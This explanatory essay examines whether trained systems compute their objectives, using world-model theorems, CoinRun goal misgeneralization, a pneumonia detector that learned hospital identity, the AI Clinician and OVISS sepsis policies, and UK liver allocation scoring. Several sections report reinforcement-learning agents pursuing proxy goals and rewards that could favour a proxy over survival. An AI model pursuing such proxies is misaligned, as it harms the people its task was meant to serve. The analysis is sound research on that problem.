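In the proof, a researcher offers the agent bets. Suppose a drug brings down a fever 35% of the time, and the agent doesn't report this rate. The researcher gives the agent a goal that involves using the drug 20 times and can be met in two ways. The agent can press a left button and then bring the fever down at most 6 times, or press a right button and then bring it down more than 6 times. The chances of success are 42% and 58%, so a perfect agent presses right. If the researcher changes the 6 to a 7, the chances become 60% and 40%, and the agent presses left. From the switch at 7 out of 20, the researcher can infer that the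 drug works about 35% of the time.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. If P is the true probability, the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the greatest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For the fever drug and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.071 when n is 101 and at most 0.007 when n is 10,001.

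Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the full state of their environment, provided δ is below one half. In the proof, an ideal agent can pick the better bet with its first action and then move at random until it achieves the goal. Only that first choice reflects what it knows, and it may be unable to tell that it has achieved the goal.

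These theorems are evidence that a system can't be competent at everything without holding some information about how the world works. They don't show that such a competent system computes its training objective.

A world model isn't an objective. The environment in the theorem has no reward function, and the goal comes from outside each time. A model of the ward might include the probability that B survives if given the bed, but that probability would be equally useful for saving B, saving money or killing B. Computing the QALY gain also requires a value for survival and a step that combines that value with the probability.

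The theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses its information. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. A giant table listing the right action for every goal would do no calculation, but it would pass their test because the researcher could work out the probabilities from its entries.

Most medical systems don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies to agents that handle many goals, while a system trained to maximise survival has one fixed goal. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false when patients can die. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results may carry no information about the probabilities, so a system that looks only one step ahead when choosing between two patients may need no world model.

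### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this question used CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the only reward is for reaching the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on this game using a standard policy-gradient method, with screen pixels as input and a reward of 10 for the coin. After training, they moved the coin to a random place. The networks still avoided obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it didn't distinguish collecting the coin from running right,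 because both earned 10 points on every training level.

A moved coin is a separating case. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the networks became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with the coin placed at random within only the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

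A policy that ignores the coin can still collect it by running into it, so the results are easy to misread. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a network trained on 100,000 levels that got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A program that ignored the screen and picked at random between running right and jumping right got it 55.50% of the time. The network's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. A second network, which kept learning from the changed levels without any reward, turned back for the coin where the first got stuck.

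Langosco and colleagues found similar substitutions in other games:

- Networks trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- A network trained to reach a yellow line, then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn points, networks trained with too few keys went on collecting every key when there were more than they could use.

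The keys example shows that a shortcut doesn't have to match the training reward perfectly. Collecting keys never earned points by itself, but keys were scarce, so picking them up was nearly always useful.

In CoinRun, the critic and the policy also learned different things from the same reward. The policy learned to move right, while the critic's value estimates followed a location at the end of the level. Anyone who used the critic to infer the policy's goal would have been wrong.

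These experiments are several years old and used small networks in simple games. They show that a correct reward can produce a competent policy that pursues something else, but not that the networks contained an objective of moving right and searched for ways to achieve it. "Move right" is a behavioural objective, so it would describe a set of reflexes for running and jumping just as well.

### The X-rays that gave away the hospital

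A medical example from the same period involves networks that predict instead of acting. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

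A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the difference came from the two systems' different rates of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score 0.861. Within each system, where that rule is useless, the network scored 0.805 and 0.733.

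Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from the pneumonia detector, to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. Technicians often place a metal marker on the patient, and its appearance differed between hospitals, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital system. These results show that the X-rays contained this information, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. They are therefore somewhat indirect evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that the detector learned to recognise hospitals.

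A further experiment makes a stronger case that it did. Zech and colleagues put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided. With 5% at each, a network scored 0.739 on the two systems and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two systems and 0.641 in Indiana. The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did at home and the worse it did elsewhere. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise.)

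The network's mistake is different from the one in CoinRun. The network was scored on how well it predicted the labels, and the hospital helped predict them, so a system that computed its training objective perfectly would have used the hospital too. The network missed the intended goal of finding signs of disease in the lungs, and better optimisation of the same objective on the same X-rays wouldn't have fixed that.

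Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A network trained only at that hospital could therefore use the machine as a clue to the diagnosis and still do well on every test the hospital ran with its own records.

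## Does a treatment policy trained on survival choose by survival?

Some treatment policies choose by an estimate of survival, which anyone with the policy's files can look up. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. It recommends the dose with the highest predicted value, which is based on survival. But the prediction comes from a simplified model of past patients and can be badly wrong about a new patient.

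### From hospital records to a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, 80% of them for training. The system covers two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels.

The developers divided each patient's record into four-hour periods and described each period with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped periods with similar values into 750 states. The system treats all patients in the same state as interchangeable. Two more states mark the end of a record, one for survival and one for death.

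Each drug has five dose levels, one for no drug and four for ranges based on what doctors had given. That makes 25 combinations. For each state and combination, the developers counted how often patients went on to each of the other states four hours later. They left out anything seen fewer than five times. These counts are the system's only information about how patients respond to treatment.

The reward is 100 for a patient who is alive 90 days after admission and −100 for one who isn't, with nothing in between. The value of giving treatment a in state s is

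Q(s, a) = the sum over next states s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where T is the share of patients who moved to s′, R is the reward for arriving there, V is the value of being there and γ is 0.99. An algorithm called policy iteration starts from random treatments, works out the value of every state under them, switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q, and repeats until nothing changes.

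Suppose survival is worth 100 and death is worth -100. After dose X, 70% of patients in some state survived, 20% died and 10% moved to a second state. After dose Y, the shares were 60%, 15% and 25%. If the second state has a value of 20, X is worth 52 and Y is worth 50, so the algorithm picks X. If it later finds a better treatment for the second state, raising that state's value to 60, X is worth 56 and Y is worth 60, so it picks Y instead. The algorithm therefore chooses by predicted consequences, including those of treatments it would recommend later.

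A hospital's software could run the finished policy by storing the value of every dose in each state and comparing them for each patient, or by storing only the dose with the highest value for each state. The recommendations would be identical, but in the second case the developers' computer has already made the comparisons, and the bedside system only looks up the result.

### What the number measures

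If a patient's chance of survival is p and we ignore the discount, the value is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

An 80% chance of survival gives a value of 60, and every 20 points is worth 10 percentage points of survival.

The discount gives the system some preference for short stays, even though nobody gave it a reward for them. It takes 1% off the reward for every four-hour step, or about 6% a day. A simulated survivor who leaves after one day counts for 94 points, and one who leaves after three days counts for 83, a difference equivalent to about 6 percentage points of survival. In Lee and colleagues' loop-diuretic system, where the discount is smaller, going home on day 2 instead of day 8 adds about 6 points, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of survival.

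A bigger difficulty is that p is a survival rate in the table of counts, and the patient's own chance may be quite different.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors give more drugs to patients who look worse, and those patients die more often. If the table can't distinguish them from the others, it will blame the drugs. Here is an invented state with 100 patients, in which doctors can see who is severely ill but the table can't:

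| | Patients | Number who received vasopressors | Survival with vasopressors | Survival without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Mild | 80 | 8 | 95% | 95% |

The drug helps severe patients a lot and never harms anyone. But 71% of the 26 patients who received it survived, compared with 94% of the 74 who didn't. The table therefore gives the drug a value of 42 and no drug a value of 87. A system that maximises this value will withhold the drug from everyone. Under that policy, 84 of every 100 patients would survive, and 88 would if everyone received the drug.

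Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias against treatment in systems they trained on the same Boston database. As part of the remedy, they formed better states by weighting the readings before clustering, according to how closely each reading tracked treatment, diagnosis and outcome. This made patients in septic shock less likely to share a state with patients who weren't in shock, though some mixing remained.

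Better clustering can't restore information that nobody recorded. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which some of the AI Clinician's developers helped write, recommends asking whether the system has access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. Palmer et al. (2019) raise a similar doubt about the AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid than doctors do. It's hard to tell whether less fluid would save lives or whether patients who needed less were more likely to live anyway.

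In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code and compared its predictions with patients' medical notes. One man had collapsed because of a large tumour in his lung, and he died within 90 days. They ran five simulations from his first recorded state using the system's recommended doses, and the simulated patient was alive at 90 days in all five. The system had recommended limited use of fluids and vasopressors, although this would have done little to treat the tumour.

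### 750 states and four-hour steps

The system summarizes patients' data over four-hour periods, which are long for sepsis. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a critique of the system, that vasopressors act almost at once. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor and the pressure can recover. The summary of that period may then show a patient with normal blood pressure on a vasopressor, and the system could learn that patients with normal blood pressure should be given one.

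Ji and colleagues found another distortion in how the records end. The developers cut each record off after 20 periods and attached the patient's eventual outcome as the next step. A patient who was still critically ill then but recovered weeks later appears in the data to go straight from critical illness to survival. The table of counts does not track how much time has passed, so it gives similar patients some chance of leaving alive within four hours, even on their first day.

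Among real patients whose records ended with discharge and survival, 4.9% were on vasopressors in the last period, compared with 52.8% of simulated patients who followed the learned policy to the same ending. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharging them from intensive care, and keep monitoring them for a while afterwards.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report that their model of patients passed a check in which they simulated 2.5 million patients treated as doctors had treated the real ones. Of the simulated patients, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 periods, compared with 14.42. But Ji and colleagues show that averages can match when the individual stays don't. In their version of the model, real stays clustered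 around a typical length, whereas simulated stays were most often very short, and longer ones were steadily rarer.

### The highest of 25 noisy estimates

Even with perfect states and no confounding, a system that chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that treatment. Suppose all 25 treatments in a state have a true value of 60, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will be on average 1.97 standard deviations above the true value, so the chosen treatment will appear to be worth about 80. This corresponds to 90% survival, while the true survival rate is 80%.

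The error also spreads to earlier states, because policy iteration calculates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. An inflated value for a late stage of illness makes the earlier treatments that lead there look better.

The choice does harm when the poorly measured treatments are worse, unlike in this example, where the treatments are equally good. Suppose doctors' usual treatment is worth 60 and the records measure it exactly. Ten rare treatments are each worth 40, but the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 20. There is an 82% chance that at least one of them will appear better than the usual treatment, and the system will then recommend it.

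The real estimates are noisy when they are based on few patients. When 80% of patients survive, the standard deviation is 10 points for an estimate based on 64 patients and 33 points for one based on six. The AI Clinician leaves out anything seen fewer than five times, but this still lets in treatments with very little evidence behind them.

Ji and colleagues give the example of a woman who was recovering well from heart surgery and whose doctors were gently removing excess fluid. The most common treatment for patients in her state was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients who received it (92%) had survived. Ji and colleagues' version of the AI Clinician recommended 848 ml and a substantial dose of vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination 6 times out of 632, and all six patients had survived.

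Six survivors out of six is weak evidence that the aggressive treatment is better than the one with 92% survival. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. Even if the aggressive treatment reduced survival to 80%, all six would survive 26% of the time. The values in the table don't take this uncertainty into account.

Ji and colleagues found more cases like this in the 100 states where doctors had used the recommended treatment least often. Doctors had used it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for the usual treatment. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the system recommended one in 87. Together, the 100 states accounted for 26.2% of the training data. Komorowski and colleagues had reported that doctors gave the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750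 states. Both findings can be true, because that leaves 237 states where doctors gave it 5% of the time or less.

Confounding makes intensive treatment look worse than it is, but noise favours any treatment that few patients have received, which in mild cases is often the intensive one. So it's unsurprising that some researchers have found such systems treating too little and others have found them treating too much.

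Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) report evidence in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* that the example with equally good treatments may not be far from reality. They trained networks on the hourly records of 33,779 patients to predict how severe the illness would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later. They then tested the networks with the true doses, with doses shuffled between patients, and with all doses set to zero. The error hardly changed, and networks trained without the doses did about as well.

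This might mean that the networks failed to use the doses, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. It might also mean that doctors mostly choose among doses with similar effects. If so, the records contain little information for ranking treatments, and the system may rank one treatment highest largely by chance.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The developers couldn't try the AI Clinician on patients, so they used records of what doctors did to estimate how well it would do, a method called off-policy evaluation. The version they used, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the system would have recommended.

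A patient's weight is the product, over all the steps, of

probability that the system would give this treatment ÷ probability that doctors would give it

A system that always picks one treatment would give a weight of zero to any patient whose doctor ever disagreed. For this test, the developers therefore made the policy give its first choice 99% of the time and divide the remaining 1% among the other treatments.

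Suppose doctors give the recommended treatment half the time. Each agreement then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so ten agreements in a row give a weight of about 926. Now suppose a second patient's doctor agreed nine times and disagreed once, choosing a treatment that doctors give 30% of the time. That disagreement multiplies the weight by about 0.0014, which brings it to 0.65. The first patient counts for more than 1,400 times as much as the second.

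The effective sample size shows how much information is left after the weighting. A common formula is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If ten of 1,000 patients have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average over 12 patients. When 80% survive, an average over 12 patients has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. An estimate from a study of tens of thousands of patients can therefore depend mostly on a handful of them.

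On a second database, covering 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' at 56.9. The outcome was death in hospital, because this database doesn't record 90-day survival. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. That comparison could be confounded in the same way as the table of counts, because patients who received much more than the recommended dose may have been sicker to start with. In a later reply, they noted that the comparison also averaged the difference between actual and recommended doses over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and then a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

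### The dispute over giving no drugs

The developers had also scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. In most of their 500 versions of the model, it scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues took this to mean that something was wrong with the model or the scoring, since nobody thinks that patients with sepsis would do better on average with no treatment.

They blamed the way the score weights patients. Some patients die even with the best care. Their deaths count against the doctors but barely affect the system's score if it would have treated them differently. A system can therefore improve its score by choosing different treatments from the doctors in the hardest cases.

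Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, using one-hour periods. In one patient they show, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the system recommended no treatment. They attribute this partly to the reward, which depends only on long-term survival and does not reward the system for learning that vasopressors raise blood pressure.

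In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree that the no-drug policy scored well. They say this is because the weighting discards everyone who received a drug, so the policy is scored on the healthiest patients. They deny that this inflates the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician doesn't come close to withholding all drugs. It recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them.

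The first part of this answer is convincing, but the second isn't enough. The AI Clinician's score also comes mostly from patients whose doctors agreed with it. Even if many of those patients received vasopressors, they may be unusually healthy or unusual in some other way, and we can't tell which from the score.

The developers' argument about the single patient is more convincing. Jeter and colleagues used different patients, different time periods and a different model, so their example doesn't show what the original system would have recommended. The patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests they had a reason that was missing from the data.

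They also have good reasons for rewarding survival instead of blood pressure. In earlier trials, treatments that improved short-term measurements such as urine output or oxygen levels sometimes made long-term survival worse. As for safety, they say the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients. (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) later used it to study how clinicians respond to such advice.)

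### Rewards before the outcome

Because survival is such a noisy signal, developers often add earlier rewards, which changes what the system computes.

Liu and colleagues trained a treatment policy with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. They also rewarded each fall in the patient's predicted risk of death over a four-hour period and penalized each rise. If the risk goes from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.5 and then to 0.2, the rewards are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3.

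These rewards add up to 0.2, which is the first prediction minus the last. The steps in the middle always cancel, if we ignore the discount. Since the first prediction comes before any treatment, the system in effect maximises

(1 if the patient lives, −1 if not) − (the last predicted risk of death)

So a treatment that lowers the last prediction by 0.1 is worth as much as one that raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. The outcome still matters most, because the prediction can't add or subtract more than 1 and the difference between living and dying is 2.

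With the extra reward, the average recommended volume of fluid fell from 485 to 419 ml per four hours. The system rejected 64.0% of the doctors' decisions as worse than its own, down from 69.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors may be aiming at something like the short-term goal. But closer agreement with doctors doesn't show that more patients would live.

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns the reward itself from doctors' decisions. It first uses clinical rules to pick out decisions that had immediate bad effects when better options were available. It trains one policy to imitate those decisions and another to imitate the rest while avoiding the bad ones, then mixes the two to get a third of middling quality. It learns a reward that reflects the differences in quality between the three policies, and trains the final policy on that reward. On a sepsis dataset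 with 19,711 patient records, the researchers estimate 19.6% lower mortality than with the best competing method. The final policy may well be better, but it learned to maximise a score for resembling good decisions, and the researchers used survival to evaluate it afterwards.

### When to start vasopressin

In 2025 the OVISS study applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision: when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients with septic shock who are already on norepinephrine. The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients it was tested on, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The main result was an odds ratio for death of 0.81 in favour of the rule (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), which would lower a 30% death rate to about 26%.

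*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examines the study in detail. The reward included −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Needing less norepinephrine is usually a good sign, but the reward counts every reduction, so several together can outweigh a higher risk of death. Suppose a treatment leads to three more reductions on average and raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points. If nothing else counted, it would gain 3 points and lose 2, so a system that calculated its reward perfectly would choose it.

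Nobody has shown that the OVISS rule makes this trade. Murray and colleagues recommend a check in which the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death. The study tested a version that weighted every part of the reward equally, but that gave death even less weight.

The odds ratio comes from past records, so confounding could also explain it. According to Murray and colleagues, an unmeasured factor associated with both vasopressin and death by a ratio of at least 1.46 would be enough. The model used 14 variables, but the study had no data on whether patients received suitable antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Either could plausibly be associated that strongly with both vasopressin and death.

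Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a smaller effect, with a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). For a group with 30% mortality, the OVISS estimate would be a relative risk of about 0.86. The trials didn't time the drug by the OVISS rule, so better timing might account for the difference. Murray and colleagues mention some observational evidence that timing matters. OVISS didn't report any use of the rule on new patients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the rule or to usual care would measure its effect on survival directly, whatever reward the system had learned to maximise.

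## Do allocation scores compute the benefit they are meant to maximise?

Allocation scores do not always compute the benefit they are meant to maximise. A score applies the same formula to every patient, so there is no hidden calculation to discover, but the formula may measure only part of that benefit, or something else.

### How the UK shares out livers

Since March 2018, the UK has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to offer donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, says on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page that the aims are to gain more life-years from donated livers and to have fewer people die on the waiting list.

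NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, sets out the steps. When a liver becomes available, super-urgent patients and a few other groups come first. If none of them takes it, a computer usually goes through the adults on the main list whose blood group and weight suit the donor, and calculates for each of them

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

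The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, disease and blood results, and 6 about the donor, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.

Some livers are allocated without the score. For about one liver in ten, chosen at random, the computer instead ranks patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, by waiting time. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped go to a local transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

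Each survival estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to past patients. The model starts from a baseline curve, which gives an average patient's chance of still being alive at each point in time, and adjusts it with a hazard ratio h:

patient's chance = (baseline chance)^h

If the baseline chance of surviving five years is 80%, a patient at twice the baseline risk has a chance of 0.8², or 64%. Adding up the patient's chances of being alive on each day gives the expected survival time, but the formula covers only the first five years.

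### What counts as survival

The two survival times in the subtraction have slightly different endpoints. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on the scheme's methods, survival on the list ends when a patient dies or becomes too ill to stay on it. Survival after a transplant ends when the patient dies or the new liver fails, whichever comes first. If a patient's new liver fails after two years, their survival is counted as two years, even if they live for decades with another one.

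Survival without a transplant is also hard to estimate, because most patients on the list get one. Doctors used to give livers mainly to the patients in greatest need. Those patients therefore left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die, which makes waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting. If half of a group of similar patients had received transplants, each of the others would count double. This works only if the data include the factors that led doctors to choose one patient over another, the same assumption that caused problems for the AI Clinician.

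The estimates of survival after a transplant are weak too. Given two patients without cancer, the model in use in 2021 correctly picked the one whose transplant would last longer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The updated versions did no better. A score can still do good by identifying who will die soon without a transplant. But calculating scores to five decimal places, as the computer does, doesn't show how well the formula predicts a particular patient's benefit.

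### Five years against a lifetime

The most obvious difference between the score and the stated aim is the five-year limit. Here are two invented patients, whose survival we'll pretend to know exactly:

| | Years with a transplant | Years without | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Patient aged 62 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

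The transplant would give the younger patient three times as many extra years, but the older patient has twice the score. Both would live at least five years with a new liver, so the score counts the transplant as equally successful for both. Their scores differ only because the younger patient would live longer without a transplant, which lowers the score.

Extending the limit to ten years would give scores of 7 and 9, so the older patient would still come first. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 12 years.

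The score also leaves out how patients feel. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations to a review of the scheme, includes an account from someone who waited over three years and was too ill to work by the second. Those years count in full as survival without a transplant, and so reduce the score. If a year of waiting were worth 0.4 of a healthy year and a year after the transplant 0.9, the gains within five years in the example would be 3.3 and 4.1 healthy years. The older patient would still be ahead, but by 0.8 instead of 2.

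The patient organisations accept that the limit was set because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. They argue that more data now exist, and that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They also quote a modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, which found that the formula predicts more benefit as patients get older. In the study, some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list would have had higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

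That pattern could arise even if the calculation is correct, because older patients may really gain more within five years. The formula would then be correctly computing five-year benefit, which differs from lifetime benefit. The formula may also overestimate how much the risk of waiting rises with age. Better data would fix that overestimate, but it wouldn't make the formula compute lifetime benefit.

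### Cancer and the choice of a starting year

The formula has a different weakness in how it ranks patients with liver cancer. It uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, so their relative priority depends heavily on the two models' baseline curves.

Those curves depended on an arbitrary choice of registration year. The models gave each year of registration its own hazard ratio, but new patients belonged to none of the years in the data, so the formula treated them as if they had joined the list in the earliest one, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. Among patients without cancer, those who joined in 2009 had 0.21 times the risk of death of those who joined in 2006. A patient with an 80% chance of surviving on the list by the 2009 figures would have a 35% chance by the 2006 figures, and would appear to need a liver far more.

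NHS Blood and Transplant's results paper, which accompanied its 2021 methods paper, compares 14 versions of the formula, all meant to compute the same benefit. The organisation's statisticians simulated how each version would have allocated 559 livers among 1,194 registrations from 2018–19. With one set of data, switching from the earliest starting year to the latest raised the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 3% to 21%.

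Cancer patients made up 21% of the simulated waiting list. The working group rejected versions that ranked them first for less than 10% or more than 21% of livers. It then replaced the baseline curves for the waiting list with ones based on published research, because few patients in its own data were still waiting after two years. For cancer, it used a study of patients who might have qualified for a transplant but never had one.

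| | Cancer patient comes top | Deaths or removals from the list | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in use in 2021 | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Recommended version | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

By these estimates, the recommended version would lose 200 patient-years, about 5%, and prevent one death or removal. This would be a strange choice if the only goal were to maximise life-years. Maximising benefit also does not require giving each disease its share of the livers. The working group wanted fairer access for cancer patients and pursued it by choosing among estimates of survival, so the resulting score partly reflects a view about fairness even though its formula includes only survival.

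There is also a good case for what the group did. A very low share of livers going to cancer patients may have been a sign that the survival estimates were wrong, and the patient-years in the table depend on some of the same doubtful estimates.

The recommended version would also have given more livers to older people. Of the registered patients aged 17 to 39, 44% actually received one of these livers, compared with 38% in the simulation. Of those aged 60 and over, 54% actually received one, compared with 64% in the simulation. NHS Blood and Transplant attributes the shift to cancer patients, who tend to be older. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the simulation gave livers to 39 more people aged 60 and over but only 16 more people with cancer.

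### Penalised for being in hospital

Another of the updated estimates is hard to believe. Among patients without cancer, the risk of dying on the list (or becoming too ill to stay on it) was 0.55 times as high for those in hospital as for those at home with otherwise identical readings. The plausible range for this ratio is 0.31 to 0.97. After a transplant, the risk was 1.2 times as high for those in hospital.

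Both numbers lower the score of someone in hospital. Suppose a patient at home has a 50% chance of surviving five years on the list and a 75% chance after a transplant. If the risks are constant over time, the score is about 270 days. If the same patient is admitted to hospital and nothing else changes, the chance on the list rises to 68%, the chance after a transplant falls to 71%, and the score falls to 26 days.

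The estimate that a hospital admission halves the risk from liver disease is implausible. Perhaps the sickest inpatients received transplants quickly, and the correction for this didn't fully work. The formula includes no check on whether its results are plausible. NHS Blood and Transplant began using updated estimates in October 2022, and set the effect of being in hospital to zero in May 2023 after its monitoring committee had discussed it.

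### The defence of the scheme, and its review

The strongest argument for the scheme is its record. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplants got no worse. They conclude that the scheme met its objectives. Livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates became more equal across ages.

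These results matter a great deal to people on the list, and they are roughly what one would expect from a score that rewards short-term need. We can't tell from them whether the scheme has increased the total number of years patients will live. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients for much longer than five years and estimate what would have happened under the old rules.

The Transplant Benefit Score was still in the policy of October 2025, with the patient's age among its inputs, but it may not last. A formal review had by then produced draft recommendations. In PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025, the charity, which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, welcomes several of them:

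- The scheme should stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- A needs-based score should include quality of life.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

Basing the score on need would change its goal as well as correct it, because the neediest patients aren't always those who would benefit most, as with patient C and the intensive-care bed. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the 2021 working group and co-written the study of age that the patient organisations quote.

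### When the formula predicts cost

The liver score estimates survival, which is part of the benefit it is meant to produce. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, rather than how much the patient would benefit from the extra help.

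Cost seems a reasonable substitute for need because sick people usually cost more, but it also depends on how much care they get. In the United States, Black patients often get less care than equally sick white patients because of poorer access and other barriers, so their costs can understate their need.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score, using scores, medical records and insurance claims from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the cutoff for automatic consideration for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Yet Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs. The score predicted costs accurately, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong.

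The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and changed only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a measure that combined health and cost, and tested it on about 3.7 million patients across the country. The new measure reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

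The new measure is much closer to need, but it still doesn't measure the programme's benefit. To compute that benefit, a model would have to predict each patient's health with and without the programme.

### Predicting the benefit or training for the allocation

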